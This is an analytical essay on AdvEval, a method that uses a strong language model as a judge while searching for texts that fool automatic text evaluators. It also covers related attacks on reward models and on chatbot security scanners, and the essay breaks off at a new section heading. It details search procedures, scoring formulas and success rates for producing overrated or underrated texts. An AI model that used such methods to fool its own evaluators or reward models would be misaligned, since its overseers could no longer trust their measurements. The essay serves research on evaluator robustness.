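# Using a strong language model in place of human raters when searching for texts that fool automatic evaluators

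## Attacking an automatic evaluator, and why people cannot rate every attempt

An automatic evaluator is a program or model that scores generated text in place of a person. Human evaluation is slow and costly, as Chen and Eger note in *MENLI* (2023), so teams that build systems for dialogue, summarisation or translation mostly use an automatic evaluator and occasionally have people check it. The usual check is to have people rate a fixed collection of texts and test whether the evaluator's scores for the same texts correlate with the human ratings.

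In an adversarial test, a researcher searches for texts that the evaluator scores very differently from people. The search may go through hundreds of candidates for a single item, and the researcher needs to know what a person would think of each one. In *Unveiling the Achilles' Heel of NLG Evaluators*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used a strong language model to provide these judgments (NLG stands for natural language generation). In their method, AdvEval, one language model writes the candidates and the strong model, called the gold evaluator, rates them in place of a person. The evaluator under attack is called the victim evaluator.

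The way older attacks worked and the cost of human raters help explain why one automatic evaluator would be used to find texts that fool another, which seems odd at first.

### What there is to attack

The oldest evaluators, such as BLEU for machine translation and ROUGE for summarisation, compare a system's output with a reference, which is a text that a person wrote for the same input. The more words and short phrases the two share, the higher the score. These evaluators need very little compute, but they don't measure meaning, so a good paraphrase can score badly.

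A later group of evaluators uses a trained neural network. BERTScore matches the words of the output to the words of the reference by how similar their representations are inside BERT, a language model from 2018. This lets it accept synonyms, but also some errors. Chen and Eger give the example of a reference about 50,000 Russian soldiers killed in Ukraine and a candidate translation about 5 Ukrainian soldiers wounded in Russia, which is semantically very close to the reference but useless as a translation. Other evaluators in this group need no reference. UniEval, for instance, is a model that answers yes/no questions about a reply, such as whether it is coherent. Working without a reference suits dialogue, where dozens of quite different replies to the same line may all be fine.

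The newest type is a general language model with a prompt that asks for a rating. Vasselli, Nohejl and Watanabe (2025), in *Measuring the Robustness of Reference-Free Dialogue Evaluation Systems*, compared two ways of getting a number out of such a model. The direct way takes whatever score the model writes. The weighted way looks at the probability P(v) that the model assigns to each possible score v from 1 to 5, and computes

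S = P(1)·1 + P(2)·2 + P(3)·3 + P(4)·4 + P(5)·5.

A model that puts 70% on a score of 4 and 30% on a score of 5 would rate the reply at 4.3.

Chen and colleagues attacked 12 evaluators: two that count shared words, seven that contain a trained model, and three prompted language models (Baichuan, Vicuna and InstructGPT).

Good agreement with people on ordinary text doesn't tell you how well these evaluators will resist attack. Vasselli and colleagues measured both. On Topical-Chat, a set of conversations about supplied facts, UniEval and a directly prompted GPT-3.5 agreed with human ratings about equally well, with overall correlations of 0.487 and 0.473 (Kendall's tau, where 1 means the same ranking). But UniEval ranked only about 1% of adversarial replies above the genuine reply, while GPT-3.5 ranked 14% above it. GPT-3.5 did worst on replies that repeated something from earlier in the conversation,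 ranking 40% of them above the genuine reply. On a second dataset, DailyDialog, UniEval ranked 76% of such replies above the genuine one. Its developers had fine-tuned it on data derived from Topical-Chat, which probably explains some of the difference between its results on the two datasets.

### Two kinds of error

Chen and colleagues write an evaluator as a function S = E(C, R, G), where C is the context (a conversation, an article), R is the response to be scored and G is the reference, if the evaluator uses one. The attacker leaves C and G alone and looks for a new R. There are two ways to succeed:

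- An underrated good text, R+, is one that people rate high and the victim evaluator rates low.
- An overrated bad text, R−, is one that people rate low and the victim evaluator rates high.

In one of their examples, a waiter has recommended a steamed fish, and the customer asks whether it is good. The original reply in the dataset calls it a very popular dish. As an R+, AdvEval produced "You'll never eat better", which answers the question and shares almost no words with the original. As an R−, it produced "I have never had it", which is a poor reply from a waiter who has just recommended the dish, although a forgiving rater might accept it.

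An evaluator prone to R+ errors will mark down a system for unexpected phrasing, while one prone to R− errors will reward bad text. R− texts were easier to find with every attack Chen and colleagues tried. They suggest that this is because there are far more bad responses than good ones. Almost any change to a decent summary will make it worse, whereas writing a second summary that is just as good takes some effort.

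### Why attacks on classifiers don't carry over

Most research on attacking language models has dealt with classifiers, such as a model that labels film reviews positive or negative. A typical attack starts with a review that the model labels correctly and makes small changes until the label changes. TextFooler, which Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) describe in *Adversarial GLUE*, ranks the words by importance, then replaces the important ones with synonyms. It finds the synonyms by comparing word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place words of similar use close together. BERT-Attack works similarly but uses BERT to propose words that fit the context. TextBugger inserts typos.

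All of these methods assume label preservation, meaning that a small edit leaves a text's correct label unchanged. If the review was positive before the edit, the attacker treats it as positive afterwards and counts any other answer from the model as an error. Because the correct label carries over from the original text, nobody has to read the edited versions, and the attacker can try as many as the computer can process.

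A small edit can change the quality of a text without changing its sentiment. Chen and colleagues take the reply "That's my favorite movie", in a conversation about a film, and change "movie" to "dish". The sentiment is still positive, so a sentiment classifier should give the same answer, but the reply is now absurd. If the victim evaluator gives it a low score, the evaluator is right, but an attacker who relies on label preservation would record a successful R+.

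Typos raise a milder form of the same problem. A misspelt word would change few people's view of whether a review is positive, but someone rating the quality of the writing might well take off a few points for it, with good reason. The old rating is therefore very weak evidence of the new text's quality, and each candidate needs a fresh judgement.

### Earlier substitutes for a human judgement

Before strong language models took on this role, researchers had two main ways to avoid asking a person.

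The first was to write editing rules whose effect on quality seemed obvious in advance. Chen and Eger used a dozen or so. They added a noun ("I love dogs" became "I love dogs and cats"), dropped words, inserted or removed negations, swapped names and pronouns, and replaced numbers, so that trade of "more than $100 billion a year" became "more than $814 billion a year". They then paired each damaged text with a paraphrase that kept the meaning, and asked only whether the evaluator preferred the paraphrase:

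m(reference, paraphrase) > m(reference, damaged text),

where m is the evaluator's score. No rater needs to look at anything, because the rule settles which text is worse. BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore did no better than chance on this test, or fell below it.

That result depends heavily on which pairs the researchers choose. Chen and Eger made the paraphrase look as different from the reference as they could, and the damaged text as similar as they could. They mention that Karpinska and colleagues ran a preference test for machine translation with different pairs and found that newer evaluators such as BERTScore mostly got more than 95% of them right.

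The rules may also produce replies that are not actually worse. Vasselli and colleagues generated 20 adversarial replies per conversation from fixed templates, with no new human ratings, and counted every one as worse than the genuine reply. That assumption seems safe for scrambled word order, but less safe for the template that strips the punctuation from "I was thinking about getting a soda", or the one that answers with a stock "I don't know, what do you think?", which is a perfectly good reply in some conversations.

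Rules work worst when the attacker wants R+. A rule that is certain to keep a text good can barely change it, so the result is unlikely to fool the victim. Chen and colleagues tried rules of this kind on ten dialogue evaluators. On average, swapping in synonyms produced a successful R+ for only 6.9% of items, and padding out phrases did so for 6.6%. But a crude rule for R−, replying with a negation of the previous speaker's line, worked 47.8% of the time.

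The second substitute was a similarity limit. A program edits the text freely, and the attacker discards any version that an automatic measure scores as too different from the original. TextFooler and BERT-Attack both use such limits. Chen and colleagues applied the two methods to text evaluators and had PhD students judge samples of the output, with three votes per text. The students called 65% of TextFooler's supposed R+ texts bad. The sampling plan implies about 160 such texts. In the restaurant conversation, TextFooler's supposedly good reply was "Sure. It's a most popular flat." In a dialogue summary, it replaced the name Jo with Qiu, which makes the summary false. The 65% figure comes from the developers of a rival method and so warrants some caution, but the printed examples are hard to defend.

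Similarity limits had already performed badly on the tasks they were made for. In 2021 Wang and colleagues applied 14 attack methods to GLUE, a standard set of language-understanding tests, and put the results of the automatic attacks through a series of filters. They reported that around 90% of the automatically attacked examples either changed the meaning or misled human annotators too. That often-repeated figure slightly overstates their data. In their breakdown of the word-level attacks, the filters removed most examples before any person saw them. They removed between 41% and 64%, depending on the task, because the examples fooled one model but not two others. Such an example may be valid even though it isn't very general.

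The examples that did reach people are the part of the breakdown that bears on label preservation. In each one, the attack had changed no more than 15% of the words, to meet a similarity limit. Five crowd workers then labeled each example, and Wang and colleagues kept it only if at least four of them chose the original label. By that standard, people rejected between 53% and 71% of these examples. That is lower than the 90% figure, but it is still more than half, even though these were classification tasks, where attacks are supposed to preserve the label.

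How often people rejected an example depended heavily on the type of edit. On film reviews, they rejected about 63% of the TextFooler examples that reached them, but only about 22% of those from TextBugger, which introduces typos. Spelling mistakes are therefore the edits least likely to change a sentiment label, but they are not much help for attacking a judge of writing quality.

For attacks that rewrote whole sentences, Wang and colleagues used BERTScore to choose the versions closest to the original. That was reasonable enough for attacks on classifiers, but it would be a strange choice when BERTScore is itself one of the evaluators under attack.

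### What it would cost to ask people

If rules and similarity limits can't determine whether a candidate is any good, the obvious alternative is to have a person judge it. Chen and colleagues dismiss this as "costly and infeasible" without doing the arithmetic, so it's worth doing.

They sampled 100 items from each dataset and gave every attack method a budget of 300 queries. The budget probably applies to each item, because splitting it across all 100 would leave only three candidates each, too few for a useful search. If so, and if each query tests one new candidate, attacking one victim on one dataset in one direction (R+ or R−) requires up to 30,000 candidates. The true number would be lower because a search stops once it finds a good enough attack.

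Next, suppose three people rate each candidate, and each spends 30 seconds on it. That seems fair for a one-line reply in a short conversation, but it is far too little time to check a summary against a full news article. Even at that speed, 90,000 ratings would take 750 hours.

Wang and colleagues' pay rates give a rough guide to the cost of human ratings. They paid crowd workers $0.40 to $1.00 for a training batch of 20 examples, and doubled the rate for the real work, which came in batches of 10. If the doubling applied to the batch, each judgement cost 8 to 20 cents. At 30 seconds a judgement, that is $9.60 to $24 an hour, which is a plausible wage. These are 2021 rates for simple labelling questions, and careful quality ratings would probably cost more now.

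The main experiments in AdvEval cover 143 combinations of victim, dataset and direction, so the sum grows quickly:

| | One combination | All 143 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates, at most | 30,000 | 4.3 million |
| Ratings, three per candidate | 90,000 | 12.9 million |
| Hours, at 30 seconds a rating | 750 | about 107,000 |
| Pay, at 8 to 20 cents a rating | $7,200 to $18,000 | $1.0 million to $2.6 million |

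At 2,000 working hours a year, 107,000 hours is more than 50 years of somebody's working life.

Ratings from the model cost money too. Chen and colleagues collect eight ratings of each text from their gold evaluator and take the mean, so the same 30,000 candidates need 240,000 ratings. The total is below $7,200, the lowest human figure in the table, as long as each rating costs less than 3 cents. That seems easy to achieve, since the model only reads a prompt and returns a single number, and they cite earlier studies that found GPT-4 less expensive than crowd workers. Still, the expense of human ratings is a weaker argument against them than the word "infeasible" suggests, because a well-funded lab could pay $7,200 to test one evaluator on one dataset if the evaluator mattered enough.

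A lab can hire more raters to finish each round of AdvEval faster, but it can't run the rounds at the same time. The model that writes the candidates sees the best earlier attempts and their scores before it tries again, so no round can start until the previous round's ratings are in.

Suppose the 300 candidates for an item come in 30 rounds of ten. If three raters waited at their screens and needed five minutes for each round, the search would take two and a half hours, and the raters would be idle whenever the model was writing. If the ratings went through a crowdsourcing site and came back the next day, the same search would take a month. Running the search again with a changed setting would take just as long.

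### Designs that ask people for less

People have taken part in adversarial testing on a large scale, but in projects that arranged the work differently. In *Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019), people wrote the attacks. Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether a statement follows from a passage, contradicts it, or neither. A crowd worker received a passage and a target label, and had to write a statement that fit the label but that the model would get wrong. The model answered at once. If it answered correctly, the worker tried again, up to five times in the first round of the project and ten times in later ones.

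Only the statements that fooled the model went to other people for checking. Two verifiers checked each one, and a third broke ties. According to the writers, the model got 18.5% of the statements wrong, so about 19 of every 100 needed checking. That makes 37 to 56 judgements per 100 statements, compared with 300 if every statement had been rated three times.

After checking, the error rate fell from 18.5% to 9.5%. Nearly half of the apparent successes didn't hold up, even though the people who wrote them were trying to write valid examples and earned a bonus when they did. The automatic attacks of that period look a little less bad by comparison.

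A verified example took its writer an average of 5.7 tries and 283 seconds. At that rate, writing a hundred would take about 8 hours, or perhaps twice that if the average leaves out attempts that writers abandoned. Even with verifiers spending 30 seconds on each judgement, the whole job fits into 20 hours. The automatic search, with people rating every candidate, needed up to 750 hours for 100 items. The tasks differ, so the comparison is rough, but a large gap would remain even if these figures were far off. It is therefore quite practical to have people write the attacks and a few others check them, but impractical to have people rate everything that a machine tries.

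*Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) turned the approach into a public platform with four initial tasks: inference, question answering, sentiment and hate speech. Writers see the model's prediction immediately and can inspect which words influenced it, and other people verify the examples that fool the model. For sentiment, the team found that workers did better when they edited a real sentence from a review than when they invented one, because the results were more varied. For hate speech, the team replaced crowd workers with analysts it hired and trained.

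One problem with testing text evaluators this way is that the work gets harder as the models get better. In Adversarial NLI, the average number of tries rose from 3.4 in the first round to 6.4 in the second, and the share of verified errors dropped from 18% to 8%. Kiela and colleagues expected to need expert linguists before long. Wang and colleagues also point out that people who write examples for pay tend to take shortcuts, which narrows the range of language they test. *Dynatask* (2022) mentions some later projects on the platform in which generative assistants help annotators create examples, which is a step towards letting a machine do the searching.

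The task matters too. All four Dynabench tasks have an answer that a second person can confirm, either a label or a stretch of text. The quality of a summary is a matter of degree, and Nie and colleagues thought it "less clear" how their method would apply to generated text. It might still work if some people wrote good replies that an evaluator scores low and others confirmed that the replies were good.

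In all of these projects, human checking can be slow without delaying the work. The writer already knows what label the text should have and needs feedback only from the model under attack between attempts, so the verifiers can check the texts later. An automatic search has no such writer, so a program that has just produced ten new replies has no reliable way to determine which are good. It needs ratings for them before it can usefully produce ten more.

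## The case for letting a strong judge stand in for people

Chen and colleagues use a strong language model to rate texts in their search. They justify this with research from 2023 that found GPT-4 judges text about as well as people do, for less money. If GPT-4's score is about as good as one more person's opinion, it can replace the human rating in the comparison in every round of the search.

The judge's score also replaces the similarity limits that TextFooler and BERT-Attack rely on, so AdvEval's generator can rewrite the whole text. A candidate that goes wrong gets a bad rating and drops out. Chen and colleagues think their attack beats the older ones because of this freedom and a better check on quality.

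### The evidence from 2023

The most direct support comes from Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They wrote 80 open-ended questions, each with a follow-up, and collected answers from six chat models. Then 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared pairs of answers and cast about 3,000 votes for the better answer or a tie. GPT-4 also judged each pair in both orders, and the researchers counted a tie if its preference changed with the order.

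Agreement here is the probability that two randomly chosen judges give the same verdict on a randomly chosen question. On the opening questions, with ties left out, GPT-4 agreed with people 85% of the time, and people agreed with each other 81% of the time. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%. The 85% figure is usually quoted, but it leaves out about a third of the comparisons between GPT-4 and people, presumably the closest ones. With or without ties, GPT-4 agrees with people about as often as another person would.

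AdvEval needs a score for a single text rather than a comparison of two. Zheng and colleagues tested this too, by having GPT-4 grade two answers separately and then comparing the grades. Agreement with people was again 85% without ties, and 60% with them. However, Zheng and colleagues warned that absolute scores probably fluctuate more than comparisons do.

Two of their other results support using a strong judge. First, GPT-4's agreement with people rose from 70% when the two chat models were of similar quality to nearly 100% when one was far better. AdvEval looks only for texts that are clearly good or clearly bad, so its judge mostly faces the easier kind of decision. Second, the researchers took 23 answers that contained a list and padded each one by repeating the list in different words. GPT-3.5 and an early Claude model each preferred the padded version in 21 of the 23 cases, while GPT-4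 did so in only two. A trick that works on weaker judges can therefore fail on a strong one, and AdvEval depends on that kind of difference between its gold evaluator and its victims. But this was only one trick, and nobody had searched for tricks that work on GPT-4.

Chen and colleagues also cite *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluation?* (Chiang and Lee, 2023) for the claim about GPT-4, but Chiang and Lee didn't test GPT-4. They tested ChatGPT and several older models, the best of which was text-davinci-003. Three English teachers rated 200 stories by people and 200 by GPT-2, a much weaker language model, for grammar, cohesion, likability and relevance to a prompt. The teachers gave the human stories higher average ratings on all four, and so did ChatGPT and text-davinci-003.

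The agreement was much weaker on individual stories. Kendall's tau between the teachers' average rating and that of text-davinci-003 ranged from 0.12 for grammar to 0.43 for relevance. The teachers didn't agree with each other very well about grammar either, so the model's ratings are not the only reason for the low figure there. But a judge can rank the averages of two large groups correctly and still misjudge many individual texts, and a search relies on the ratings of individual texts.

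Chiang and Lee also tested something close to what AdvEval does. They took news headlines that TextFooler and two similar methods, PWWS and BAE, had altered to fool a classifier, and asked how well each altered headline kept its meaning, on a scale of 1 to 5:

| Attack | Teachers | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 1.88 | 2.06 |
| PWWS | 1.85 | 2.49 |
| BAE | 3.02 | 3.71 |

ChatGPT detected that the headlines had got worse, but it rated them more leniently than the teachers did in every row. In a search for R+, leniency is the dangerous kind of error, because a lenient judge will accept damaged texts as good.

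Text-davinci-003 was cheaper and faster than the teachers. One teacher charged $140 to rate 200 stories, while the model rated them for less than $5, or under 2.5 cents a story. That price covered 12 ratings per story, with three sampled answers to each of four questions. Collecting the teachers' ratings took over a week, including recruitment, while collecting the model's took a few hours.

Chiang and Lee's own advice was more modest than AdvEval's use of their work. They recommended model ratings as a quick check while a team is developing a system, and human ratings before the system goes into use. Also, neither of these studies tested PaLM 2, the Google model that did all the judging in AdvEval's main dialogue experiments.

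### How the search works

AdvEval treats both the victim and the gold evaluator as black boxes, which means that it can submit texts and read the scores but can't look inside. For each item, the search goes like this:

1. The generator receives a prompt with the context (say, the conversation between waiter and customer), a description of the task and an instruction to write a response with a higher score. It writes some candidates.
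2. The gold evaluator rates each candidate eight times on a 100-point scale. The mean of the eight is the gold score. The victim evaluator scores the same candidate, and the program converts its score to a scale of 0 to 100.
3. The program combines the gold score and the victim's score into one number, the feedback score.
4. The ten candidates with the highest feedback scores so far go into the next prompt together with those scores, in ascending order.
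5. The search stops when a candidate reaches a preset feedback score or when the rounds run out. The candidate with the highest feedback score is the result.

The prompt lists earlier attempts but gives no advice on how to improve on them. Chen and colleagues expect the generator to find improvements by combining good attempts or by moving further in a direction that has raised the score. They borrowed the idea from Yang and colleagues' work on using language models as optimisers. Keeping only ten attempts makes the prompt shorter and cheaper.

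In a search for R+, the prompt may also include the criteria for a good text, such as that a summary must be factually consistent with its article. Without them, the generator tends to start writing bad responses, because the victim gives those low scores, which raises the feedback. When Chen and colleagues removed the criteria in tests on UniEval, the R+ success rate fell from 68% to 61% on news summaries and from 33% to 28% on dialogue summaries.

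In each experiment, the same model generated the texts and served as the gold evaluator. That model was PaLM 2 for dialogue and for all R− texts. For R+ summaries and questions, Chen and colleagues switched to GPT-4 because PaLM 2 kept inventing facts.

### The feedback score

The feedback score is a weighted difference:

- for R+, feedback = α × gold − victim
- for R−, feedback = victim − α × gold

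The weight α sets how much the judge's score counts relative to the victim's. Chen and colleagues used α = 1 for every task without tuning it, so the feedback in their experiments is the difference between the two scores.

In an R+ example with invented numbers, the gold evaluator rates a candidate 85, 90, 80, 85, 90, 75, 85 and 90, for a mean of 85. If the victim rates the same text 20, the feedback is 85 − 20 = 65.

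Comparing that text, candidate A, with two other invented texts shows what α does. Candidate B is a mediocre reply that the victim scores very low. Candidate C is an excellent reply that the victim scores fairly high.

| | Gold | Victim | Feedback, α = 0.5 | Feedback, α = 1 | Feedback, α = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 85 | 20 | 22.5 | 65 | 405 |
| B | 60 | 5 | 25 | 55 | 295 |
| C | 95 | 60 | −12.5 | 35 | 415 |

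With a low α, B wins, and the search favours any text the victim scores low, including texts that deserve a low score. With a high α, C wins, and the search drifts towards good texts that the victim correctly scores high. Only A, which wins at α = 1, is the kind of text the attacker wants. A wins for any α between 0.6 and 4, which is a wide range, but other candidates would give other limits.

### What counts as a success

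A high feedback score isn't enough for an attack to succeed. In an R+ attack, the gold score must be above 70 and more than 40 points higher than the victim's score. In an R− attack, it must be below 30 and more than 40 points lower than the victim's score. The first condition is meant to ensure that the text is clearly good or clearly bad, and the second that the victim has misjudged it.

Candidate A passes both tests. Candidate B's gap of 55 is wide enough, but its gold score of 60 is too low, so the attack fails. That seems right, since it is a smaller mistake for the victim to mark down a mediocre reply than a good one.

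Because the search ranks candidates by feedback alone, it could in principle place a failure above a success. B fails, but its feedback of 55 would put it ahead of a text with a gold score of 75 and a victim score of 30, which passes with feedback of only 45. This can't happen once the feedback goes above 70. Victim scores don't go below 0, so for R+ a gap of more than 70 requires a gold score of more than 70, and the same reasoning works in reverse for R−.

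The second condition doesn't require an extreme victim score. If the gold score is 100, a victim score of 59 is enough for an R+ success. In practice, the victims' errors were much larger than the rule requires. Their average score was 18.1 on the final R+ texts and 85.4 on the final R− texts.

The rule also ignores texts of middling quality. If an evaluator were very bad at telling a fair summary from a good one, AdvEval would not reveal it. Chen and colleagues list this among the method's limitations.

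### The rating prompt

The gold evaluator receives the conversation and the candidate reply in the dialogue prompt, and scores the reply from 0 to 100. The score has five parts worth up to 20 points each: coherence, relevance, whether the reply moves the conversation along, accuracy, and suitable language. A reply with mixed strengths should get about 50.

Chen and colleagues used human ratings to tune the model's prompt for judging dialogue. They started with a single sentence asking for the relevance of the reply on a scale of 1 to 100, then ran an automatic procedure that rewrote the prompt until the model's scores matched human ones more closely. The human scores came from public collections of rated dialogue replies. For summaries, they used a prompt that another team had optimised automatically. For questions, they wrote step-by-step instructions by hand: give a low score if the article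 doesn't answer the question, otherwise check whether the supplied answer fits.

All this tuning happened before any attack began. It made the judge agree more closely with people on replies like those in the collections, which nobody had written to exploit a difference between two scorers.

All three prompts tell the model to output only the score. Each rating therefore takes less computation, which matters when every candidate needs eight, but the judge doesn't explain its verdict. Zheng and colleagues count the ability to do so as one of the two main benefits of a model judge. The dialogue judge has to add up five partial scores without writing any of them down. If it gives "I have never had it" a 15, nobody can check whether it objected to the reply's accuracy or its tone.

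The list of five also makes some of the disagreements harder to interpret. Chen and colleagues chose relevance as the quality to test in dialogue and describe the rest of the list as supporting information. But a blunt reply can be fully relevant and still lose points for not moving the conversation along. If the victim measures only relevance and scores that reply highly, part of the gap comes from the two scorers measuring different things. The 40-point margin gives some protection, since a reply would have to lose all the marks on two of the five parts to open a gap that wide.

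### Results

Chen and colleagues ran the attack on 100 items from each of 11 datasets. Four contain dialogue, three contain texts to summarise, and four contain articles from which a system must write a question that fits a given answer. They attacked eleven of the twelve victims in these main experiments and tested the twelfth, InstructGPT, in a separate, smaller experiment.

The table gives average success rates. The figures for the older attacks are means of the dataset averages, for whichever attack did best.

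| Task | AdvEval, R+ | Best older attack, R+ | AdvEval, R− | Best older attack, R− |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | 84.8% (see below) | 21.6% (TextFooler) | 92.5% | 54.8% (BERT-Attack) |
| Summaries | 85.0% | 31.6% (TextFooler) | 58.8% | 23.9% (BERT-Attack) |
| Questions | 60.6% | 35.5% (TextFooler) | 92.7% | 60.7% (changing the question word) |

The 84.8% for dialogue comes from the paper's running text, but the averages for the four dialogue datasets in its results table (92.2%, 90.5%, 87.0% and 79.3%) have a mean of 87.3%. The other five AdvEval figures match their tables, so 84.8% is probably a mistake, though nothing important depends on it.

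BLEU failed on every R+ item in all 11 datasets, as you'd expect from an evaluator that counts shared words, since the generator only has to write a good response in different words. AdvEval found R+ questions against Baichuan-7B for only 11% to 25% of items, but its R− success rate against the same victim was 99% or 100%. Even the crude rule of swapping the question word ("who" for "when", say) worked on it between 66% and 91% of the time. Baichuan-7B seems to give almost any question a high score, which makes it hard to catch underrating a good question but also makes it a poor evaluator.

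The comparison is somewhat unfair to the older attacks. TextFooler and BERT-Attack search against the victim evaluator without the gold score, even though that score helps decide whether they have succeeded. AdvEval receives the score after every round. Some of AdvEval's lead must come from this, but its lead on R+ texts is so wide that the extra information is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

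Chen and colleagues also tested whether fine-tuning could make a victim evaluator more resistant to attack. They fine-tuned PoE-Large, a trained dialogue evaluator, on its original data mixed with about 3,600 AdvEval texts, then did the same with a similar number of TextFooler texts. On DailyDialog, training against TextFooler greatly reduced that attack's success rates, from 52% to 9% for R+ and from 27% to 6% for R−. Training against AdvEval barely changed AdvEval's success rates, which went from 95% to 93% for R+ and stayed at 98% for R−.

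Chen and colleagues suggest that AdvEval's texts are too varied and complex for the victim to learn a simple defence, whereas TextFooler's odd synonyms are easy to spot. That's plausible, but the judge may also have misrated some of the AdvEval texts, giving them wrong labels that would have made it hard for the victim to learn from them. The experiment can't distinguish between these two explanations.

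### Taking the judge out

To find out how much the gold evaluator contributes, Chen and colleagues ran a version of the search in which the feedback was the victim's score alone. That amounts to setting α to 0. The success rates fell sharply (R+ first, then R−):

| Victim and dataset | With the gold evaluator | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| UniEval, DailyDialog | 95% / 96% | 34% / 6% |
| UniEval, DREAM | 98% / 96% | 53% / 9% |
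| Vicuna-7B, DailyDialog | 98% / 88% | 33% / 4% |
| Vicuna-7B, DREAM | 92% / 84% | 34% / 2% |

The pattern makes sense because the generator is a competent writer. Even when the feedback rewards only low victim scores, at least a third of its replies are good. For R−, the feedback rewards high victim scores, and the easiest way to get a high score is to write a good reply, which is useless as an R−.

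So the search does need a second opinion, but the drop doesn't show that the judge is a good substitute for people. The success rule itself uses the gold score, so the search is bound to do worse when the gold evaluator no longer guides it.

The ablation could give much the same result even if the judge's scores had nothing to do with dialogue quality. Suppose the gold evaluator gave 100 to every reply with an even number of words and 0 to every other reply. With that score in the feedback, the search would quickly find replies that have an even number of words and that the victim scores low, and the rule would record R+ successes for nearly every item. Without it, only about half of the final replies would have an even number of words, so the success rate would drop to around 50%.

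Early stopping also exaggerates the drop. Chen and colleagues explain that the search without the gold evaluator tends to end too soon because the victim's score alone quickly reaches the stopping threshold. A better comparison would use all 300 queries and bring in the judge only at the end, to pick the best candidate. That would separate the effect of using the judge to guide the search from the effect of using it to pick the final text.

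Chen and colleagues also had people label 780 of the texts because their success rate depends on a model's judgments. Trust in the judge has to rest on that check, since the success rates and the ablation would come out much the same with a bad judge.

The same difficulty has turned up in security testing. Automatic scanners attack a chatbot with thousands of prompts and report how many attacks succeeded, with a program deciding what counts as a success. *When Scanners Lie* (2026) compared two such evaluators on identical chatbot responses. They disagreed on more than 5% of the responses in 22 of 25 attack categories, and on 97% in one category. Across those 22 categories, one evaluator was right 89% of the time and the other 72%. A scanner's reported success rate therefore depends partly on its evaluator.

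### Newer judges

Chen and colleagues used 2023 versions of PaLM 2 and GPT-4, and much stronger models are available now. Nobody seems to have published a replication of AdvEval with a judge from 2025 or 2026, although related projects use parts of its design. This is a pity, because the code is public and the experiment would be cheap.

The general case for model judges has held up reasonably well, with some limits. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) concludes that they are a viable alternative to people for basic quality and security checks, but it didn't test whether someone could deliberately fool the judge. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) cites work by Thakur and colleagues in which only the largest models agreed reasonably well with human exam graders, and even those tended to be lenient, a fault Chiang and Lee also saw in ChatGPT.

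A judge can agree very closely with people when it has a narrow question to answer. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) tested attacks on GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, using an automatic verdict on whether each response had the meaning the attacker was aiming for. Three people labelled 300 of the responses without seeing the verdicts. The attack success rate was 79.3% by the automatic verdicts and 77.7% by the human labels, and the two matched on 93.7% of individual responses. This is encouraging for adversarial material, but whether a response has a particular meaning is a much more definite question than whether a reply is good.

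Like AdvEval, *Evolution without an Oracle* (2025) puts a judge inside a search. In its evolutionary search, a program repeatedly varies its best attempts and keeps the ones that the judge prefers. The method is meant for tasks where quality is subjective and no formula can measure it. To keep the judge consistent, it first breaks the task into specific requirements, much as AdvEval's dialogue prompt breaks a score into five parts. Unlike AdvEval, the search has no victim and aims only to produce something good.

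Ludwick and Hsiao (2026), in *SANE*, provide the most recent example of using models in place of human checkers, and they test the judges themselves. In their system, Claude Opus 5 reads the description of a scorer and invents tests for it. One test for a toxicity scorer takes a neutral paragraph about a neighbourhood energy programme and adds a sentence comparing the residents' association to a daycare room, which shouldn't lower the toxicity score. Three GPT-5.2 votes then decide whether the test suits the scorer, whether the new text makes the intended change, and whether the expected result follows.

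Of 133 proposed kinds of test, 77 survived, and 31 of those exposed at least one fault in a scorer. Nobody checked GPT-5.2's votes by hand, and Ludwick and Hsiao say that human annotation would be needed to estimate how often the votes were wrong. When they ranked 11 judge models by how many of the faithfulness tests each one passed, the ranking was close to that of a separate benchmark with human labels (a rank correlation of 0.85). This is indirect evidence that the votes were useful, because such a match would have been very unlikely if GPT-5.2 had been approving tests more or less at random.

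This supports the use of model judges, but under easier conditions than AdvEval's. GPT-5.2 only had to decide whether an added insult makes a paragraph more toxic, not score either version. Opus 5 also wrote its tests without seeing which ones GPT-5.2 approved, so nothing pushed the tests towards cases that GPT-5.2 gets wrong.

The nearest relative of AdvEval deals with reward models, which are automatic evaluators used in training chatbots: the training pushes the chatbot towards responses that the reward model scores highly. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, looked for bad responses with high scores, which makes them R− texts. They trained a language model to write responses that maximise

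victim − λ × second scorer,

as long as the victim's score stays above that of an ordinary response. This is AdvEval's R− formula with λ in place of α. They tried values of 8, 10 and 12 for λ, so the second scorer weighed much more heavily than in AdvEval. When they gave the two scorers equal weight, the success rate in a simulated setting fell from 93% to 16%. The scales differ, so this doesn't mean that α = 1 was a bad choice for AdvEval, but it does suggest that Chen and colleagues should have tried some other values.

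The second scorer in this search is another reward model, which is far cheaper to run thousands of times than a large judge. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025) goes further and looks for a reward model's failures without any calls to a larger language model, partly because of the expense. Bukharin and colleagues brought in large judges only after the search, to confirm that the responses were worse than ordinary ones, and had four people do the same for 50 responses per method. The success rates were:

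| Reward model under attack | According to people | According to DeepSeek-R1 | According to Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Gemma 27B | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-Nemotron 70B | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron 340B | 79% | 76% | 82% |

The top and bottom rows support the case for a strong judge, but the middle row weakens it. People found that 83% of the attacks in that row had worked, while Llama 405B confirmed only 24%. Some of that gap may come from the scoring, because a model's preference counted only if it stayed the same when the two responses were swapped. A judge that often changed its answer with the order would confirm few attacks even if it did not actually prefer the bad texts.

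Model judges erred in both directions. When TextFooler attacked the Skywork model, its success rate was 20% as judged by people, 2% as judged by Llama 405B and 56% as judged by DeepSeek-R1. Bukharin and colleagues warn that their own attack may work much better than model judges indicate, because the bad responses may fool the judges too.

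## The case that optimisation undermines any fixed stand-in

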